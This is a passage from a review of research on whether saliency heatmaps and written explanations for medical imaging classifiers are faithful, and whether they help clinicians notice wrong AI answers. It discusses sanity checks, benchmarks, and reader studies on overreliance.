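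Researchers had begun to find such problems several years earlier. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classified handwritten digits. The first received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b from the pixels x, with weights w and a constant b. If the input shifts by m, changing the constant to b − w·m cancels the shift:

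w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The two networks are identical after this step and give the same answers, but some of their explanations differ. One method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. For a black pixel with a gradient of 2, it gives 2 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 × (−1) = −2 in the second, so the pixel goes from irrelevant to relevant. Integrated Gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks when its baseline was an image of zeros, but not when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the shift, they could make it appear in the heatmap with either baseline.

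How software encodes grey values is part of preprocessing, and a radiologist looking at the film can't notice it. Sarpong and Commey now treat sensitivity to the baseline as a consequence of the method's assumptions, and want researchers to state which baseline they used. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses only later layers, so a shift that the first layer cancels exactly can't change its map.

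A year later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps, which have crisp outlines, barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

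Guided Grad-CAM also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had created it to compensate for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the fine lines of Guided Backpropagation. Those lines could show a cat's stripes, for example, where Grad-CAM alone marked only the cat. An overseer might have taken the lines as evidence for a claim about which features the network used, even though the lines hardly depended on what the network had learned.

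*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports that five of eight saliency methods failed the random-weights test on one dataset and two of eight failed it on another. All eight were worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained specifically to do so.

Later work also found weaknesses in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because noise never resembles the earlier map. They also showed that randomising the last layers leaves much of the earlier processing intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they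 blurred the regions each map highlighted and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than several methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test.

Researchers still use the test in modified form. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised most. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passes on chest films: after they randomised the final layer of DenseNet-121, the new maps correlated with the old ones at only 0.03. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM had already passed in 2018, and it still coloured the area that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had blocked.

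A more direct test hides the marked areas and measures how far the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on seven heatmap methods for a breast MRI classifier. They removed patches in the order each map ranked them and averaged the model's confidence over the removals, so a lower score means a better map. When they excluded the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.347 and 0.355. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models. Still, the result suggests that an intervention test can mislead if the altered image looks unlike the training data.

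### What the impossibility theorem covers

For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the problem goes deeper than choosing a good test. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues puts an exact limit on what their scores can guarantee. Suppose someone uses only these scores to decide whether a model responds to a watermark. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging a model that does respond, taken over all such models. Specificity is the lowest probability of clearing a model that doesn't. The theorem states that

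specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that responds to the watermark, there will be some model that ignores the watermark but is wrongly flagged just as often. Flagging each model at random with an 80% chance would do equally well.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline extends beyond that neighbourhood, as an all-black image usually does. Second, the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with different behaviour further away, as ordinary neural networks are. The proof works because the scores depend partly on what the model does near the baseline. Changing the model there can give the feature any desired score without changing how the model responds to images like the one on the screen.

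The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, in which case the scores do reveal its behaviour. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but covering a nodule is not a small change. Grad-CAM is outside the theorem too, because it doesn't divide the difference from a baseline among the pixels, but this doesn't guarantee that it is reliable.

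Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy, running the model many times, also falls outside the theorem, but it can be slow. They calculate that for ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 runs would produce no false alarms and detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

### Which location claims a heatmap can support

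A heatmap provides the strongest evidence when the network averages its final feature maps and the software places the map correctly. Each cell's value before clipping is then its exact contribution to the score. With a 7 by 7 grid, the map can support the claim that much of the evidence for a nodule came from the upper part of the right lung, give or take 5 or 6 cm. Strictly confirming this would still require an intervention test, because each cell also draws on pixels outside it. The map can't show whether the output depended on a 1 cm nodule or on the rib that crosses it, and it can't support any claim about the nodule's edge.

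Blank areas are even weaker evidence, because a cell that lowers the score looks the same as one that contributes nothing. If the hospital's marker is in a blank corner, it may still have affected the score. For networks without the averaging step, even a claim about which lung mattered needs a separate test.

That test can work at a much finer scale than the map. In a 224-pixel model input, a 1 cm nodule is about six pixels wide and five high. A program can replace those pixels with nearby lung texture, run the model again, and compare the drop in the score with the drop after the same change to a patch of healthy lung. Repeating this with other replacements would show whether the result depends on what was put in the nodule's place. The test can't locate anything more finely than one pixel of the model input, which covers 1.6 by 1.9 mm of film, no matter how sharp the film looks on the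 radiologist's screen.

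## Does a plausible heatmap mean the model is right?

A heatmap supports at most a rough location claim, but overseers also use it to judge the correctness claim. The answer seems right if the colour lies on something that looks like disease, and doubtful if it lies on a shoulder or in a corner of the film. This inference works only if plausible maps accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers can test that without a reader study by comparing maps with radiologists' outlines and with the correct answers.

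### The 2022 benchmark

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues from Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard Medical School. It tested seven heatmap methods on ten chest findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a map scored a hit if its hottest pixel fell inside their outline. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave a human score for comparison.

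Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network did best overall, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. Heatmaps did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* states the group's conclusion in its title.

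Saporta and colleagues scored only X-rays on which the network had correctly reported the finding, so the network was right even when the heatmap missed. The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes (AUROC 0.969), yet the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. They could not tell whether the network had relied on something other than the device or the heatmap had failed to show what the network relied on.

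Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) compares the benchmark's radiologists with language models that accept images. But the benchmark measures how often heatmaps look good only when the model's answer is right, and an overseer also needs to know how often that happens when the answer is wrong.

### What a good-looking map is worth

An invented example shows how the two rates combine. Suppose a classifier labels lesions on mammograms as benign or malignant and is right 80% of the time. The hottest point of its map falls on the lesion in 70% of the right answers and in 65% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 560 of those have a map on the lesion. The other 200 are wrong, and 130 of those have a map on the lesion too. By Bayes' rule,

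P(right | map on lesion) = (0.8 × 0.70) / (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.56 / 0.69 ≈ 81%.

A good-looking map raises the overseer's confidence in the answer by about one percentage point. A map that misses the lesion lowers it only to 77%. An overseer who rejected every answer with a poor map would catch 70 of the 200 errors but also discard 240 correct answers.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Here it is 70/65, or 1.08, which moves the odds of a right answer from 4 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence would take a ratio of 4.75. If the 70% rate stayed the same, the map would have to fall on the lesion in no more than about 15% of wrong answers. A map that marked the lesion for every right answer would still be useless as a check if it also did so for every wrong one.

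### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues compared the heatmaps for right and wrong answers. They trained two classifiers, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested both on 25,554 other films from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked every film for up to twelve findings, making 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings a model reported were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors that could have been visible in the heatmaps.

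The Grad-CAM maps were again worse than radiologists at locating disease. Across 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of DenseNet-121's maps and 38.1% of the transformer's, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Hit rates varied widely: DenseNet-121's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of cases of thickened pleura (the lining around the lungs) in Hanoi.

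A hit rate can't be computed for a false alarm, because there is no disease to hit. The team therefore measured plausibility by "anatomical enrichment", which compares the colour on the chest with the area the chest takes up:

E = (share of the map's colour inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers 55% of the film and contains 88% of the heatmap's colour, E is 0.88/0.55 = 1.6. An evenly coloured map scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the film accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

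For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct reports and false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the finding is real.

They then asked how well enrichment separates correct reports from false alarms, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison they used the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the cut-off for reporting a finding. Finally, they built an error detector from that confidence and from how well the model's outputs agreed on a film and its mirror image, and measured what enrichment added to it. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

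| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change when enrichment joins the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the model was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector never raised the AUROC by more than 0.005. Allowing for sampling error, the results rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any of the three sites.

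Hanoi is the only place where the map clearly helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A yes-or-no sign with an AUROC of 0.618 might appear in 70% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. In the mammogram example, such a sign would raise confidence that the model is right from 80% to 86%, a useful gain. But the model's own confidence was a better guide in Hanoi too. Keeping the half of the reports with the highest confidence cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50%.

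### Why the relation reversed

A hospital could not have used the Hanoi signal without local labels. At the NIH, among reports made with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector calibrated there treated a concentrated map as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, a concentrated map was evidence that the report was right, so including the map made the detector worse. When the team recalibrated the detector with Hanoi labels, the map's weight changed from −0.071 to +0.348, but AUROC rose by only 0.009, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM maps between the NIH and Hanoi, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

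Much of it probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose enlarged hearts always produce concentrated maps and thickened pleura always produces diffuse ones. Concentrated maps will then go with errors at a hospital where the model's reports of enlarged hearts are mostly wrong and its reports of thickened pleura are mostly right, and with correct answers at a hospital where the opposite holds. The map wouldn't help anyone at either hospital judge a particular report of an enlarged heart. The real data look similar. Within single findings, DenseNet-121's enrichment had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

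The labels may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from the text of radiology reports and contain errors, so in some of the "false alarms" the model had probably detected real disease and the map had highlighted it. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label.

Single-site results can look much more encouraging. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three lung cancer classifiers with LIME and found that wrong predictions consistently went with marks outside the lung tissue and correct ones with marks inside it. An overseer there could have learned a useful rule for spotting errors. But although the three classifiers' probabilities agreed at a rate above 0.99, they shared less than 0.26 of their "explanatory signal". Given the reversal between the NIH and Hanoi, such a rule needs checking at each new hospital before anyone relies on it.

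Enrichment is a crude measure of what a radiologist would call plausible. It scores colour on a nodule the same as colour on healthy lung on the other side, so a finer measure might do better. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one measure of plausibility and ran no test with readers. But to use a finer measure, a radiologist would first have to judge whether there is a nodule, and the map was supposed to help with that judgement.

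The maps did help identify missed findings. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, the weak evidence for it was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. Confidence already captured most of this, but with local recalibration, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi. The team still thinks a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset the cut-offs. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 caught fewer than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs with the cut-off set on NIH films, although its scores still ranked the Stanford films well.

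### Striking features attract colour

A wrong answer may also come with a plausible heatmap, because many heatmap methods mark whatever stands out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help in telling them apart. The third had no watermarks. They then applied five heatmap methods to test photographs with and without the watermark.

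Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer a clue. The maps barely reflected this. With all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the importance of an average pixel when the watermark was there, and about average importance when it was not. The watermark's presence explained at least 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained at most 3%.

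The heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The maps were partly right, because the watermark did affect these networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test photographs where it appeared mainly on dogs. But an overseer who saw the watermark highlighted would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. A person would see the same photograph, and the networks classified about as well as before. Adding the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP, a variant of SHAP, gave to that area instead of raising it, while two of the other methods still gave the area more importance. As in the earlier experiment with shifted pixel values, a change that no overseer could notice altered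 what one method marked.

The experiment used one type of network and did not include Grad-CAM, so it can't directly explain the results from the three sites. It is still relevant to medical images, where lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue and a map may mark a bright nodule because it is bright.

Heatmap methods can agree because they respond to the same striking feature. All five of Clark's methods marked the uninformative watermark in the standard photographs. This weakens a common defence of heatmaps, that agreement between methods deserves more trust than any one map. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, makes this defence. It accepts that attention weights (the numbers that set how strongly a model combines different parts of its input) are not faithful explanations by themselves. The developers therefore offer several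 kinds of map, reasoning that the methods fail in different ways.

### Right answers with poor maps

Poor maps are also common when the answer is right. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify three types of brain tumour on MRI slices from 233 patients. The network was right about 94% of the time, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in only 27% of slices. For pituitary tumours, it was right 95% of the time, but the hottest point fell on the tumour in only 7% of slices. An overseer who rejected answers with misplaced maps would have rejected mostly correct answers.

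Those maps may still have accurately shown what the network relied on. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this collection can be guessed from parts of the slice outside the tumour, partly because of how people chose the slices. The network could therefore have been right for a reason that would fail at another hospital. If so, a map that highlighted areas outside the tumour would be a fair warning about the model, even though the answer was correct.

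Akter and colleagues then trained a second network whose maps were also meant to flip or crop in the same way as the image. Its maps hit the tumour in 36% of slices. They compared the two networks on three faithfulness tests that remove or restore the marked parts of the image. The new network did better on one (0.78 against 0.73), worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and the same on the third (0.57). The team trained each network from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. Even so, developers can evidently make maps look much better without making them consistently more faithful.

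How often a map misses also depends on the patient. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both appear white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide them. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 mammograms with a malignant lesion, using three networks. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others. A randomly placed point would have done slightly better in dense breasts than in others, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

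Differences between the cases explain much of the gap. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks that the maps locate poorly, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts. Adjusting for this and for features such as lesion size reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 8, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

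Jaheen also ran an intervention test, comparing the effect of filling in the lesion with the effect of filling in other areas of the same breast. The networks relied less on the lesion when the breast was dense, so some of the poor maps probably reflected a real weakness in the classifiers. Radiologists had found a lesion on every one of these films, so the data don't include cancers completely hidden by dense tissue.

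### Can a better test pick out the maps to trust?

If a hospital tested heatmap methods for faithfulness and showed radiologists only the maps that passed, the results could depend on whether the test blackened patches or excluded them. Poolpol and colleagues, whose breast MRI classifier gave different results for the two, found that which heatmap methods did well also changed. HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order with blackened patches (0.358 against 0.355, where lower is better) but clearly better with excluded ones (0.417 against 0.512). The two best methods, Grad-CAM and one that combines attention with gradients, swapped places, though by small margins.

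In cancer cases, most of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis marked the lesion, yet their scores on the whole test set differed widely. Looking at the maps would not have shown which methods scored well.

### Larger models and different inputs

Current vision-language models are much larger than these classifiers and can also mark a region themselves when asked, but their marks aren't necessarily reliable. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that four leading general models and two medical ones located targets in medical images poorly. The average overlap between the models' boxes and the correct ones was between 0.05 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. A box always placed in the centre of the image did about as well.

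Most of the heatmap tests also didn't vary the mismatch between what the model and the human see. Chapagai and colleagues, for instance, shrank every film to 320 by 320 pixels, so their results can't show whether heatmaps would be a better guide if the model received more detail. The watermark experiment, with its reversed brightness scale, is an exception.

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* tested models on only the correct region of each image. Accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers fell by between 0.9 and 18 percentage points, probably because cropping removed context the models had been using. If so, a box or heatmap marking exactly the right region would have shown an overseer only part of what the answer depended on.

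## Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong answer?

When an AI model wrongly flags a finding on a chest X-ray, the heatmap usually looks about as plausible as the one for a real finding. Clinicians might still catch the error, because they have the full-size image and their own training. Researchers test this in reader studies. They give clinicians a set of cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and compare the decisions clinicians make with and without an explanation.

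Studies need to report results separately for right and wrong advice. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing raises average accuracy as long as the AI is usually right, but it also increases overreliance, which is accepting wrong outputs. An explanation helps an overseer notice errors only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

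### Gains that may come from persuasion

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with advice that was always correct. Marking where the condition was visible on the image raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. But a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%, so the gains can't show whether the marks improved physicians' judgement or only made the advice more convincing.

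In a 2022 online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice was right on six X-rays and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that had informed the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example films. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians also sided with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their usefulness ratings for the two kinds of advice didn't clearly differ, so they may not have noticed the influence. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether boxes cause more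 overreliance than advice alone.

### What happens when the explanation is text

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison that includes written explanations, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few lines of text.

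The AI's diagnosis alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Adding a text explanation increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1. Because there were only two possible answers, lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that more people agreed with it. The text therefore increased agreement with right answers by 4.8 points and with wrong answers by 6.5 points.

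Average accuracy still rose most with text, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, because the AI was right on ten photographs out of twelve. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, text would give the better average whenever the AI was right more than 58% of the time:

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58.

A developer who chose explanations by average accuracy could therefore pick the kind that makes errors hardest to notice. The evidence for this is moderately strong. Text explanations widened the difference between the AI's effect when it was right and its effect when it was wrong, and this change was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant by itself.

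GPT-4V, an older vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote the text, so the text could not have been a faithful account of how the classifier reached its diagnosis. GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, with instructions to justify that diagnosis from the image. It rarely invented signs of disease and more often cited real but ambiguous ones. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. A person who checked the photograph would find the asymmetry and might take the diagnosis as confirmed.

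Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 9 points better with text than with similar photographs, and 11 or 12 points better than with heatmaps. They apparently followed bad text almost as readily as good text. Xu and colleagues caution that their instructions may have made the text sound confident, and that other models could have different effects.

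Doctors also rely too much on text explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a text explanation for 20 and with both for 20. It was right for 70% of the X-rays.

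Averaged over all films, participants were similarly accurate in all four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants still ranked text as the best kind of explanation and heatmaps as the worst. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice.

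Three radiologists had scored how factually correct each explanation was, separately from the advice. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow at the base of a lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants who were given a text explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than participants who were given none. Checking the text against the image would not have protected them, because much of the text was true.

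In the same experiment, explanations helped when their quality was a clue to the quality of the advice. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, the heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the pairing was reversed, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

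Kayser and colleagues' study can't show how often that happens in a hospital, because they picked films so that good and poor explanations were about equally common. In the three-site test by Chapagai and colleagues, a plausible heatmap was at best a weak sign that the model's answer was correct.

### Heatmaps that halved the errors

The most favourable result comes from mammography. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The AI graded how suspicious each mammogram looked on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use for the same purpose. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades by one step.

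AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives counts for two kinds of overreliance. Automation bias meant following a wrong grade that appeared before the radiologist's own decision, and anchoring bias meant abandoning a correct first reading after a wrong grade appeared. Without heatmaps, automation bias occurred in 65 of 180 cases and anchoring bias in 61 of 180. With heatmaps, the counts fell to 32 and 31. The combined share of manipulated cases that led to a biased decision fell from 35.0% to 17.5%.

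The two least experienced radiologists improved most. Their automation bias, the share of manipulated cases in which they followed the altered grade, fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one manipulated case out of six. On mammograms with unaltered grades, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, but this gain includes the effect of the AI's advice as well as the heatmaps.

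Some of the improvement may have other causes. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third round, after reading every mammogram twice and working with an AI whose grades were often wrong, so practice or growing distrust of the AI could have reduced their errors. A coloured map may also prompt a second look regardless of what it marks, as random highlights seem to have done in the fake-review experiment. Testing for this in mammography would require a group of radiologists who see random or shuffled heatmaps.

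### Heatmaps from biased models

A larger experiment with hospital clinicians found much less benefit. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

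Other advice came from models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. This advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which an attentive clinician could have noticed. But they improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

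The table collects the main results. Except in the rows for Pesapane and Kayser, each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the explanation was added to the AI's prediction.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Heatmap | 90.1% accuracy, against 86.2% without AI | Biased decisions fell from 35.0% to 17.5% |
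| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | +1.5 (ordinary model) | +2.3 (biased model), could be chance |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | Heatmap added to text | −5.7 if the explanation was poor | +7.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Similar photographs | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Text | +4.8 | −6.5 |

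### Does skill protect the reader?

Several results suggest that skilled readers resist wrong advice better. In Pesapane's experiment, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong grades less often than the juniors even without heatmaps (30.0% against 41.7%). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares radiology residents before and after a breast imaging rotation. Misleading AI estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on cancers. The advanced residents chose the right next step for 96% of cancers with misleading estimates and 88% with accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

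In the clinical part of the skin disease experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the condition in each photograph. Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians were more likely than lay people to recognise the AI's mistakes, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

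The physicians had to name the disease themselves, which was far harder than the lay people's task of choosing between two answers. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis loses no accuracy. If the physicians were no better than 11.5% on the photographs that the AI got wrong, they could have copied every one of its errors and lost at most 11.5 points. The lay people started at 69.7%, so they could lose much more. The result therefore suggests that physicians seldom gave up a correct diagnosis, but we can't tell from it how often they noticed that the AI was wrong.

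To separate skill from difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as "deferential" if every correct answer came on a case where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians. But a physician with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would still have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two cases wrong that the AI also got wrong, and so of counting as deferential. Part of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect how much each group knew rather than how readily it followed the AI.

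The type of explanation also had a less clear effect on physicians. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7 points with text explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. With text explanations, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI, which helps an overseer decide when to ask for a second opinion. But when physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, text explanations increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 points, the largest increase for any type of explanation.

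In at least one experiment, specialists did better with explanations than with plain advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 points over standard AI. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used explanations that combined text with marked regions of the image. Dermatologists' confidence rose, and so did their trust, which is an improvement only if the added trust goes mainly to right answers. Xu and colleagues note that the dermatologists' accuracy didn't differ significantly.

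Readers also differ in ways other than skill. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding prototype explanations, which compare parts of the scan with typical examples, cut it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than with predictions alone. Because errors in age are a matter of degree, the experiment measures general accuracy more than the ability to notice a wrong answer.

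### Does a visibly wrong heatmap give the error away?

Kayser and colleagues found direct support for this idea. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. There was no similar pattern for text explanations. A heatmap that highlights a shoulder is easy to dismiss, whereas a paragraph that gets the disease wrong can still contain accurate observations and the usual vocabulary of a radiology report.

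Showing clinicians the biased models' heatmaps left most of the harm in place, even though the heatmaps visibly marked irrelevant areas. The clinicians may have looked less closely than Kayser's participants, who had to rate the usefulness of every explanation and earned double pay if they were in the top fifth for accuracy. They may also have ignored misplaced marks, which is reasonable for a clinician who knows that heatmaps often miss the disease even when the answer is right.

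Whether a clinician notices a wrong answer probably depends on both the reader's skill and the heatmap's appearance. A radiologist needs to know where pneumonia can appear on a film before a misplaced mark can look suspicious. That doesn't explain why junior radiologists gained most from heatmaps in Pesapane's experiment, although they also had the most errors to correct. The experiment had two readers at each level, so the pattern may not hold for others.

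### How the researchers produced the wrong advice

The source of the errors may explain much of the disagreement. Pesapane's team changed the AI's grade after the model had produced it. If their software computed the heatmaps from the model's original output, radiologists could have noticed that a heatmap didn't fit the changed grade. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same computation as the wrong answer, so the two may look entirely consistent.

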